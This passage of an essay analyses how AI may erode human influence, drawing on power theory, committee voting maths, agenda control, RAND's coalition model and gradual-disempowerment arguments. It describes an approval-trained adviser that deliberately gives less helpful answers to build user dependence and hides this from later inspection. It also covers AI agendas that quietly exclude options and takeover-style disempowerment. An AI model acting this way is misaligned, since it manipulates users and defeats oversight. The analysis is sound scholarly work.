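The argument for relying on better advice assumes that people can tell when advice is better. In the third experiment, participants' confidence was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. When they earned money for correct answers and learned after each answer whether it was right, they overrode 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% without payment and feedback, and followed its correct ones slightly more often. But a person who asks an AI whether to leave a marriage may wait years for feedback,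 and will never find out how the other choice would have gone.

Some judgements also have no track record to consult. The resident can use an AI to find out which species live in the forest, how many jobs the development might bring, and perhaps whether his view of the forest conflicts with something else he believes. But the AI's accuracy about species does not make it an authority on how much he cares about them. If he only asks whether to support the project, the answer will depend on how the AI weighs wildlife against jobs, and he may mistake that weighing for a fact.

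### Trusting a doctor

Patients defer to doctors on questions they cannot judge, and most people think this sensible. Sharma and colleagues compare relying on AI to relying on a doctor. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes what a patient understands about her own health, so there is always potential for disempowerment. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interest. They note that medicine has responded to this risk with ethical training and principles such as respect for the patient's autonomy.

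How much a person defers therefore cannot be what separates trust from surrender. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that will end the pain in a patient's wrist but leave her fingers stiff. He knows what the operation does, but she is the one who knows how stiff fingers would affect her life. If she is a violinist and agrees without either of them mentioning the violin, she has given up a judgement that only she could make, even if everything he told her was true. If he asks about her work and she then accepts his advice without understanding the anatomy, she has kept that judgement. The tracking test for machines works here too, since we can ask whether the advice would have been different if she had cared about different things.

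She also has reasons to trust the surgeon that don't depend on whether she finds him convincing. An examining body licensed him, a court can hold him liable for negligence, and she can get a second opinion. Someone who trusts a chatbot because it is fluent and agrees with her has only the conversation to go on, and the experiments suggest that this is poor evidence. Training chatbots partly on thumbs-up ratings may also make them less likely to give unwelcome answers, just as surgeons might stop giving unwelcome diagnoses if their training depended partly on patients' approval.

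These are not differences between humans and machines as such. Some surgeons never ask what their patients do for a living, and many patients know nothing about their surgeon's record. An AI adviser could have an independently tested error rate for the type of question it is asked, and could ask what the user cares about before recommending anything. Trusting a good doctor might then have more in common with relying on that AI than with relying on a careless human. The managing director of the tool manufacturer could reasonably rely on such a system for prices and delivery times. She would still have to decide for herself whether to keep a slow supplier that employs half a village. If she only asks for the best supplier, the system's default weighting will determine the answer.

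Some people may knowingly want to give up more than this. Some of the Claude.ai users called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission to eat or sleep. Sharma and colleagues do not treat voluntary submission as harmful in itself, though they think the risk is greater without informed consent. A person who understood what she was doing and still wanted it might be acting on her own values. But the choice stays hers only while she can reconsider it, which is hard if she would turn to the same chatbot for advice.

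## Influence: what would have been different

A resident can study the plan to clear the forest, decide by his own values that he opposes it, and send the council an objection. He still has no influence if the council would have approved the plan without his letter. Influence is harder to observe than a signature or a vote, because it depends on how what happened compares with what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

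### Comparing two outcomes

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), treated power as a relation between people. One person has power over another to the extent that he can get her to do what she would not otherwise do. William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) presents Dahl's measure as a difference between two probabilities. Suppose the tool manufacturer's purchasing agent keeps a slow supplier 90% of the time if the managing director asks it to, and 60% of the time if she says nothing. Her influence over that outcome is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the agent kept the supplier 90% of the time either way, she would have no influence, even though she would usually get what she asked for.

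*Studying Power*, from Who Rules America?, also quotes the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the chance of realising one's will even against resistance. Dahl's comparison is easier to apply to software because it does not require resistance. An agent can leave the director without influence even if it never objects to an instruction.

Influence is always over something in particular. Dahl wanted to rank US senators by their power over foreign policy and, separately, over taxes, and a senator might be high on one list and low on the other.

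The answer also depends on what we imagine changing. On Friday the caseworker could have clicked "grant" on any of the sixty claims, and the office would have paid the claimant. If we imagine a different click, she had complete influence over the result. But she would have approved the recommendation whatever the file contained, so the result stays the same if we imagine different facts, or a caseworker who cared more about hardship. To measure whether her judgement affects the claimant, we have to vary the facts or her values, because varying the click measures only the power that comes with her job. If we varied only the clicks, we would conclude that people had a great deal of influence in a society where everyone held a veto but nobody had time to use it.

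### A committee with two AI members

In a group, one person can rarely change the result alone, so the measure has to allow for how the others vote. Suppose five people decide by majority and each votes yes or no at random. A member's vote is pivotal, or decides the result, if the other four split two against two. That happens in 6 of the 16 ways four people can vote, a probability of 0.375.

Now suppose two of the seats go to AI systems that always vote alike, perhaps because they are copies of one model. A human member is pivotal only if the AIs vote one way and both of her human colleagues vote the other way, which happens with probability 0.25. The AI pair decides the result whenever the three humans disagree among themselves, which happens with probability 0.75. People still hold 60% of the seats, but each has lost a third of her influence, and the AI pair has three times as much influence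 as any one person.

The loss comes from the AIs always agreeing. If they voted independently of each other, each human would still be pivotal 37.5% of the time, and two humans who always followed the same party line would have the same effect as the AI pair. The three humans can still win any vote by agreeing with one another, but they would lose that ability if a third copy of the model took a seat. The calculation treats votes as coin tosses, which real votes are not, to describe how much power the rules give each member before anyone knows what the members want.

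### Who sets the options

In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people who study only the decisions a group makes will miss the power to keep matters from coming up for decision. This is agenda control, or power over which options reach the people who decide. The tool manufacturer's recruitment agent has it, because the head of personnel chooses freely among ten applicants and never hears of the other 390. Riker describes a related idea from the political scientist James March, that influence is the ability to restrict the possible outcomes.

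Sometimes controlling the order of the votes is enough to decide the outcome. Suppose three directors must choose between suppliers A, B and C, and an AI agent schedules the votes. From best to worst, the first director ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. In votes between two suppliers, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Supplier chosen |
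|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

The agent can therefore get any supplier it likes, although humans cast every vote and nobody overrules them. If the directors all foresee the second vote and vote tactically in the first, each schedule produces a different winner from the one in the table, but the agent can still find a schedule for each supplier. Its power to choose the winner depends on the directors' preferences going round in a circle. If one supplier would beat both of the others, it wins in any order when the directors vote sincerely, and the agent could stop it only by leaving it off the list.

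In 1974 Steven Lukes added a further form of power, shaping what people want so that they never object. If the musician hears mostly generated songs for a few years, she may come to want the kind of chorus her generator usually writes, and she would then choose it freely every time. It is hard to say what she would have wanted otherwise, because everyone forms their tastes under some influence, such as parents, friends or radio stations. Researchers can test particular influences by randomly assigning people to different systems and comparing what they want afterwards, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with political opinions, but they cannot observe how the same musician's tastes would have developed under different influences.

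Dahl's comparison can include both additions. We can ask what would have happened if the head of personnel and the musician had chosen differently, given the options and tastes they had. We can also ask what would have happened if the head of personnel had seen other applicants, or if the musician had heard other music.

### Power and luck

People can get what they want without having any influence. In a 1980 essay, the political philosopher Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. He distinguished luck, the success a person would have had anyway, from the difference her own efforts make.

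The committee shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose an outsider with no vote happens to want whatever the AI pair wants.

| Person or system | Probability of being pivotal | Probability of getting the preferred result |
|---|---|---|
| Each human on the all-human committee | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Each human alongside the AI pair | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| The AI pair | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Outsider who always agrees with the pair | 0 | 0.875 |
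| Outsider whose wishes are unrelated to anyone's vote | 0 | 0.5 |

The lucky outsider gets her way more often than any human with a vote. A satisfaction survey would rank her above everyone who doesn't share her tastes, but it wouldn't show that she has no power. Likewise, the fact that people like an AI-run service doesn't show that they control it.

### Why influence matters if outcomes are good

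One argument for keeping influence while things are going well is that it insures people against a change in luck. Suppose an AI system plans a city's buses, and a woman gets frequent service because her street happens to be profitable. Then fuel prices rise and the system cuts her route. She has a remedy if residents can change the system's priorities or replace it, but if they don't already have that power, they may be unable to get it after the service has gone bad.

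Suppose people keep their influence as insurance in case an arrangement goes badly wrong, and this makes decisions worse by an amount k each year. The arrangement has a probability p of going badly wrong in a year, and influential people would prevent the resulting loss L with probability q. Keeping their influence is then worthwhile if pqL is greater than k. Better AI lowers p. If people would catch few failures, as with the testers who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, q is low too. But L could be enormous if nobody could reverse the loss.

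*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of restoring it. People could survive and prosper materially in that condition. In their view, delegation alone doesn't produce it, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the AI and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The insurance argument therefore supports having a usable way to correct or replace the bus system much more strongly than having a person approve every timetable.

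The self-government argument goes further. On this view, people are entitled to decide the matters that govern their lives even if someone else would decide better. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* recalls Isaac Asimov's fictional Machines, which keep their motives secret from the people they guide, and warns against relying on AI to decide for us, not just to assist us. The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination explains what could be wrong with even kind guidance. A servant whose master could interfere at will is unfree, however rarely the master does so. Out of a similar concern, Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me* sets conditions for democratic legitimacy, including that AI-mediated decisions stay under identifiable human authority and are transparent enough for people to contest.

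The argument is about the influence that voters have together. An electorate that can dismiss its government has influence that the bus passengers lack, even if no single ballot has ever decided an election. This is true even though one voter among millions has so little influence that she would hardly notice losing it.

Welfarists hold that only how well people's lives go matters in itself. They can accept the insurance argument in full, since it is about avoiding bad outcomes, and they can count the enjoyment people get from taking part as a benefit. But they reject sacrificing other people's welfare for the sake of self-government. If an AI allocates hospital beds so that more patients survive, insisting on a less accurate human committee means more patients die, and the dignity committee members gain from deciding does little for those patients.

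This is a serious reply, but someone has to decide which outcomes are good. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* defines disempowerment as a loss of causal influence by humans or by the values they endorse. A welfarist might accept humans losing influence as long as their values still governed. But people revise their values. A planner that followed what a city wanted in 1960 might still be clearing neighbourhoods for motorways. It can keep up only by responding to what residents now think, which gives them some influence. The welfarist's remaining option is to claim that an AI could learn what is good for people without giving their opinions special weight, which is easier to believe about hospital survival than about how a city should be laid out.

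The two camps disagree most sharply about a system that is certain to stay good, and nobody can offer one. Until somebody can, the insurance argument matters most in practice, because both sides accept it. But it gives welfarists no reason to want people to keep more influence than they can use well.

### RAND's model of deciding groups

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models how decision-making power moves from people to AI. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. The model is based on decisive coalitions, which are sets of members who can settle a choice by acting together. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

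They propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The all-human committee has ten minimal coalitions, one for each group of three people. After the two AIs join, there are still ten under the voting rule, but only one is entirely human. Treating the identical AIs as a single member with two votes leaves four. The AI pair needs any one human to agree with it, while the humans can win without the pair only if they are unanimous.

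Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which people can lose their collective agency:

- Human disenfranchisement leaves fewer people in decision-making roles because organisations automate them out. If the committee simply dropped two of its five members, each of the remaining three would be pivotal half the time. They would gain influence while their former colleagues lost all of theirs, so an average taken over those still in the room would rise.
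- AI enfranchisement makes AI systems members of the deciding group, as when the two AIs took their seats.
- AI agenda control lets AI systems shape the alternatives that reach human decision-makers, as the agent did with the three directors. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three, because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

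In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Three copies of one AI on the five-member committee would produce this state. A jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, all its members, so a monitor would have to check who is in the coalition before raising an alarm.

Boudreaux argues that people might be unable to come back from such a state because the AIs would have to decide to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many interlocking institutions would be costly and complex. He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and whether an AI's authority covers one task or many. He cares most about the trend, because each act of delegation may be reasonable on its own.

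These warning signs reveal problems that the coalition measurements can miss. Anyone who read only the benefits office's rules would count the caseworker as a decisive coalition of one on every claim she approved on Friday, and would not see the problem shown by her sixty waiting claims.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. A weak version of that rule, requiring only one human, would achieve little. On the committee with two AIs, every minimal coalition already includes at least one human, yet the AI pair still decides three votes in four. They also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which is harder to satisfy in name only. RAND is also developing "agency audits"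 to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, so it is not yet known how well the approach works on real institutions.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats a deployed AI system as a rule for turning people's preferences into outcomes. It uses social choice theory to judge which procedures would let a group control the system.

### Advice that builds its own influence

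Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks how much power an AI can gain if, unlike the committee's AIs, it has no vote and can only talk. Some AI safety researchers have proposed limiting a system to answering questions, an approach known as boxing, reasoning that people are free to ignore the answers. Oberman objects that this freedom can shrink as people use the system. For example, a driver begins by checking an assistant's directions, stops because they are usually right, and a year later cannot work out the route alone.

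His central quantity is ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round she does what the adviser recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes:

ε in the next round = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.01 and δ is 0, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 1% of the time after one message and about 14% of the time after fifteen.

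Oberman measures the person's power by the best result she can guarantee whatever the adviser says. He measures the adviser's power by how far it can move events from the course they would have taken without it. He proves that as ε rises, the best result the person can guarantee gets worse or stays the same, whatever her goals are.

The main result concerns an adviser that developers have trained to win approval. In each round, it can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful message that makes the person more dependent. The second option earns less approval now but more later, because in this model people who rely on an adviser more also rate it more highly. Whether it earns more approval overall depends on how long the relationship lasts.

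In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds dependence loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval. If sent in the first round, it gains 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the later gains add up to about 0.097, so the best strategy is to answer helpfully every time. In a session of 16, they add up to about 0.102, which makes building dependence worthwhile. If the relationship never ends and reliance never fades, his formulas imply that the adviser would build dependence for 64 rounds, until the person followed it about 47% of the time. It would then give only helpful answers, so an inspector who saw only the messages from round 65 onward would find nothing wrong with them.

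A check at launch therefore offers little protection. It can certify that ε is low on the first day, but the conversation then raises ε. A limit on ε enforced from outside restricts how much of her guarantee the person can lose, although the adviser may still have an incentive to build dependence up to that limit. Wiping the adviser's influence often enough removes that incentive, but a trusting user may still rely heavily on the adviser within one session. Neither measure reverses harm already done, such as a house sold on bad advice.

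Oberman's overall index of loss is lower when an adviser actually helps. This is sensible for measuring welfare, but the index can miss a loss of influence. Suppose an adviser only ever recommended what a person would have done anyway. Her results would be as good as before, so the index would show no loss, but the value she could guarantee would fall as she relied on the adviser more. In Barry's terms, she would have become lucky in her adviser. The value she can guarantee is therefore a better guide to her influence than the index.

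The proofs depend on strong assumptions. The adviser must be able to recommend anything the person might have done, which is reasonable for a language model. The person must either follow the advice or act as if she hadn't heard it. A real driver might infer from an odd turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who can use advice this way can guarantee at least as much. The link between reliance and approval is also an assumption, and Sharma and colleagues' results on user ratings and a preference model give it only mixed support.

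The model also holds the person's goals fixed, so it leaves out the power to shape what people want, which Lukes described. It does not account for skills that fade through disuse, and its guarantees cover only one person with one adviser. As Oberman notes, an institution that enforced a limit on reliance would itself consist of people who use AI. The 15-round session is also only an illustration, so a chatbot company should not treat it as a safe length for a conversation.

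### What an index of influence would need

Sienicki and Sienicki observe that there is no agreed single scale for measuring either the capabilities of AI systems or society's capacity to control them. There is none for human influence either, but the arguments so far put some constraints on what a measure of it could be. Two of Oberman's conditions for a measure of power apply directly. It must capture how far people steer outcomes rather than how lucky they are, and it must be zero when their choices have no effect, however pleasant the results are.

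An index also has to cover who sets the agenda, or it would give the three directors the highest score. It has to count systems that always act alike as a bloc, and it must be clear whose influence is being measured, since the director may gain some of the influence her suppliers lose. It should weight decisions by importance, because a person who approves a thousand stationery orders has less influence than one who chooses the rule for dismissals. It needs to track changes over years and include some test of whether people could take a task back. For example, the tool manufacturer could switch off its purchasing agent for a week to see whether anyone still knows how to buy steel.

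Counting the humans present fails most of these requirements. People held 60% of the committee's seats and cast 100% of the directors' votes, but in both cases an AI had more say than any one person. The override rate is a little more informative, but a low rate is ambiguous, as it was in the Polish employment offices. Counting overrides also misses influence people exercise earlier. If the director writes clear priorities and the agent follows them, she may never need to override it, even though different priorities would have changed half the orders. The head of personnel could reject nine of his ten applicants and still have no say over the other 390.

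*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how far AI assistants support their users' agency. This is useful for comparing assistants, but a user with a supportive assistant may still have no effect on the firm or council she is dealing with.

A firm can estimate influence more directly by experiment. It could run the purchasing agent on the same quotations under two sets of priorities and count how many orders change. It could also replace some of the agent's ten shortlisted applicants with others drawn at random from the 390, without telling the head of personnel which are which. If he often hires the random ones, the agent's shortlist has been affecting his hiring more than he realised. Nobody can rerun a national economy with different customers or voters, so at that scale researchers have to infer influence from indirect signs, such as the share of national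 income paid for work (the labour share).

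## Influence that comes from being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* claims that people may lose most of their influence over society because the economy, the state and culture stop needing them. Kulveit and colleagues think firms, governments and individuals could bring this about by following ordinary incentives.

Their argument has five main premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work, taxes, compliance and attention.
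2. AI can remove most of that need.
3. Votes, purchases and protests will not make up for the loss, because much of their force comes from the same need.
4. Competition penalises firms and countries that keep people in place when AI is cheaper or faster.
5. The economy, the state and culture will not reliably correct one another when one of them stops serving people.

Some researchers conclude that people could permanently lose their influence. Researchers have data on how governments treat citizens whose taxes they don't need, on what AI can do, and on how well rules restrain competitors. They have no data on a society that can run without people, so that part of the argument has to rely on analogy.

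### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or grow richer but have less and less control over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, even though the economy as a whole is rich.

Suppose people direct 90 units of a country's resources and AI systems direct the other 10, under instructions so loose that people's wishes have little effect. The resources people direct grow by 3% a year and the rest by 15%. After 20 years, people direct about 80% more than at the start, but only half of the total. After 40 years, they direct more than three times as much as at the start, but only a tenth of the total, even though household income would have risen every year.

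If AI-run businesses also bid up the price of land and energy tenfold over those 40 years, people's money, having roughly tripled, would buy about a third as much of either as before. Many people might then be unable to afford a home, even if entertainment were almost free.

The distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment also applies to politics and culture. In a relatively disempowered society, the state could have low crime, efficient offices and regular elections while its politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. In an absolutely disempowered one, citizens live under rules they cannot understand, enforced by a state that treats them as a nuisance. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences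 than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states.

A welfarist might accept relative disempowerment if people's lives kept improving. Hardly anyone would accept absolute disempowerment, but predicting it requires further assumptions, such as that AI-run businesses will outbid people for land and that no government will intervene.

### Oil states and the intelligence curse

A rentier state gets much of its income from a resource such as oil, so it depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as evidence that governments pay less attention to people they do not need. Drago and Laine develop the comparison at length in their essay series *Intelligence Curse*. The curse is that governments and companies lose their incentive to invest in people once AI does the work. In this account, nobody with money has an incentive to fund a school, even though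 parents may still prefer human teachers.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the oil curse, because an oil state still needs soldiers and officials, and its rulers know that the oil may run out.

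The record of oil states is more varied than the word "curse" suggests. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had had a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, lists Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

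Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on their people when they see a threat to their own hold on power. Fear of citizens can therefore partly replace the need for them as a reason to spend, although AI-run surveillance and policing might reduce that fear too. Omanis got much better healthcare but could not replace the ruler who provided it. In Barry's terms they were lucky in their ruler, so Oman is closer to relative disempowerment than to absolute disempowerment.

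Some countries with resource wealth have stayed democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Botswana has held multiparty elections since independence in 1966, even though diamonds became one of its government's main sources of revenue. Its voters removed the ruling party in 2024. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens, 2013) presents a formal model that fits these cases. In the model, if institutions do not already limit leaders' discretion when the government comes to rely on resource money, leaders have little reason to create such limits afterwards. If the same is true of AI, established democracies would begin in a better position than most oil states did, because they already have such limits.

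Researchers who have compared many countries disagree about whether oil wealth makes them less democratic on average. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 states and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for them to become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appears from about the end of the 1970s, after many governments had nationalised their oil and begun to keep more of the profits.

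Who receives the money therefore seems to matter. *The Resource State* blames direct state ownership of natural resources, which lets rulers capture the income centrally. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) adds that oil is the easiest industry to tax and that its high initial costs favour state ownership. AI also needs enormous investment, but private companies own most of the leading systems, and their profits are easier to move abroad than an oil well. Companies so rich that they don't need the state might then be a greater danger than a state with enough income to do without its citizens.

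On the whole, this evidence supports a modest version of the premise, that needing people's taxes gives a government one reason to serve them and that institutions can supply others. It can't establish that need is the main reason. Drago and Laine name two more, the moral and political ideas of the Enlightenment and the wealth that made generosity affordable. All three grew over the same centuries, so their effects are hard to separate. No oil state has ever stopped needing people altogether. Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, so its success doesn't show what happens when a government doesn't need its people at all.

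### Whether AI can remove the need

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. Organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit much from a new technology. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and retrain the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect much human work to shift towards specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them.

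People may also become more valuable for a time if AI can do only part of their work. Suppose a buyer at the tool manufacturer spends a tenth of her week inspecting steel and the rest comparing quotations. If the AI purchasing agent takes over the quotations, she can inspect ten times as much steel, and the firm may pay her more because her inspections now limit how much it can buy. If a robot later inspects the steel as well, the firm has no reason to pay her more than the robot costs.

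Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, which Drago and Laine mention, some tasks stay out of AI's reach, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Whether people stop being needed therefore depends heavily on whether there are tasks that AI cannot take over. Rising wages today would fit both the optimistic and the pessimistic view, so they cannot settle which is right.

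Current evidence shows that AI is improving rapidly but still needs a lot of human help. OpenAI's agents have quickly become better at tasks lasting a few hours, yet the best agent in SemiAnalysis's test completed few of the long professional jobs it attempted. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) concludes that AI-written software is still uneven in quality and depends heavily on people to check and maintain it. The paper also warns that companies may cut the jobs in which people learn these skills. Society would then have too little of the human judgement it still needs, which is a different problem from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

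Continued need for some workers doesn't protect the rest. If AI did everything in a region's dairies except repair the bottling lines, the four technicians who could do that would have more influence than ever, and their former colleagues would have very little. The argument requires only that AI do enough tasks to leave most people with nothing to bargain with, not that it do every task. This outcome is still a forecast. Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine quote, puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence level at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125, and describes both figures as guesses.

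### Votes, property and AI advocates

People whom no employer needs might still keep some influence through votes, property and legal rights, as pensioners do. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But those governments still need workers, many of whom are pensioners' children or hope to draw a pension themselves. If AI systems ran the tax office and the police, a minister who ignored an election result would face no general strike and no officials refusing his orders.

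*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, doubts that bargaining power is what protects people now. It argues that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, with or without AI, but that societies hardly ever unite against someone who isn't a criminal. The post finds no real argument that enough AIs would collude against humans, since AIs in China and America are unlikely to cooperate much, and it predicts that checks and balances will last. It also questions whether humans were ever in control.

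However, Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require collusion. Farmers replaced horses with tractors without anyone conspiring against horses. A lone worker is safe today partly because rival employers want people like her, but their rivalry will not help her if none of them want such workers. The argument also assumes only that humans had some influence to lose, not that they were ever fully in control. The post's point that developers have copied advanced models cheaply is more persuasive, because cheap copying might let many people own useful AI.

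*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from an AI safety forum, disputes the claim that humanity as a whole would lose economic power, mainly because humans would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. Even if AIs were paid, cheap copying might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Owners also lose nothing by letting AI invest for them, so competition gives them no reason to hand over the property itself. The notes accept that a small fraction of people would own most of the capital. The argument is a good reply to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it offers little reassurance to people who live on wages and own no shares.

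Property can also fail to keep its owners powerful. In an interview with Wilbin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, recalls that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats were competing with other people, who had legal rights and ambitions of their own. An investor today can also buy a small share in thousands of companies, including new ones, which an eighteenth-century earl could not. But an owner who tells her AI only to earn as much as possible has little say over what it builds to do so. She keeps the income and the power to buy things with it, while other people have neither.

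AI could help the rest by working for them. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that everyone could have one. A claimant's AI could read every rule in the benefits system, find that the office had refused thousands of people over insurance payments, and help them appeal together. This would make her legal rights much easier to use, but it would not give the department a reason to respect those rights if the department could safely ignore the courts.

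So votes and property have some force of their own, at least in societies where other people are still needed. We can only judge by analogy whether they would keep that force once hardly anyone was needed, and the examples of pensioners and earls suggest different answers.

### Competition and rules

Firms have obvious reasons to replace people with AI. They can copy a system for the price of the computing power, run it all night, and avoid the payroll tax and minimum wage that come with an employee. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and workers who expect automation will invest less in training, which makes automation even more attractive. Governments face similar pressure if relying on AI makes a rival's army or economy faster.

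Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with independent AI agents. For example, one speechwriter might write everything herself while another sends out AI drafts almost unchanged and finishes five times as many speeches. If clients choose the faster writer, a person still holds the job, but the speeches may express values that neither he nor his clients would have chosen.

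Regulation can remove the competitive disadvantage of keeping human workers if it binds every company in the market. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and created inspectors to enforce the ban, so mill owners who obeyed did not have to fear that competitors would undercut them by employing children that young. Similarly, a law could require every benefits contractor to employ enough caseworkers to read the files.

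Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. Suppose a firm saves g by dismissing its reviewers, inspectors catch offenders with probability d, and the fine is F. Breaking the rule is profitable if g is greater than dF. With a fine of €10 million and a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected penalty is €2 million. That deters the firm if it would save €1 million, but not if better AI raises the saving to €5 million. The regulator can keep the rule effective by raising the fine or using AI to inspect more firms, but this requires continual adjustment by a government that still wants the rule to work.

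Agreements between countries are harder because no authority can fine a superpower for breaking them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but manufacturers could develop affordable substitutes. Giving up much of AI's economic and military value would be a far greater sacrifice. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries made that sacrifice, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had the least influence.

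*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful about coordination because only a few states and companies lead in AI. Their leaders will deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and honest AI advisers could warn them before they lost control. Its guess is that a few people gaining nearly all the power and a catastrophe caused by AI with harmful aims are each ten times as likely as everyone being disempowered while AI systems reliably do what their users intend.

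They also describe a case against this optimism. If about twenty companies in several blocs built leading systems, and hundreds more adapted and sold them, customers might prefer flattering AIs to truthful ones. People could start to believe that an AI's own projects deserved a growing share of the economy, partly because the belief excused what they were already doing. Coordination among a dozen leaders would help little if millions of users did not want to be warned.

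### When one system is supposed to rescue another

People who lose influence as workers may struggle to regain it as citizens, because they also lose leverage over the government. If the tool manufacturer dismisses its staff, the government could tax the firm and pay everyone a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The payment solves the immediate problem of income, but it gives the government leverage over the former workers, who now depend on it for money and no longer fund it through their taxes.

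Other remedies may shift the burden in the same way. A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gets more power over what they can say and read. Giving voters more direct control of the government makes it more responsive, but also more vulnerable to whatever has shaped the voters' opinions. Influence between these systems can work for or against people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to sway governments and public attitudes.

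Tobacco is also an example of eventual correction. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and fewer than 12% did in 2022, after researchers, courts, governments and changing customs had worked against the industry. This fits the claim that correction is unreliable, since it took decades and came too late for millions of smokers. But tobacco companies never provided most of the government's revenue, and a state that depended on taxes from AI companies would have more reason to avoid offending them.

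The terms of the payment determine how much of the burden shifts. A benefit that caseworkers can withdraw gives the state more leverage than an equal payment to every resident, because the state cannot use an equal payment to punish individuals. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Residents' entitlement thus depended on politicians, though residents could vote them out. Shares that people own outright would depend less on annual decisions, but the owners would still need a state to enforce their ownership.

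### Whether people would resist

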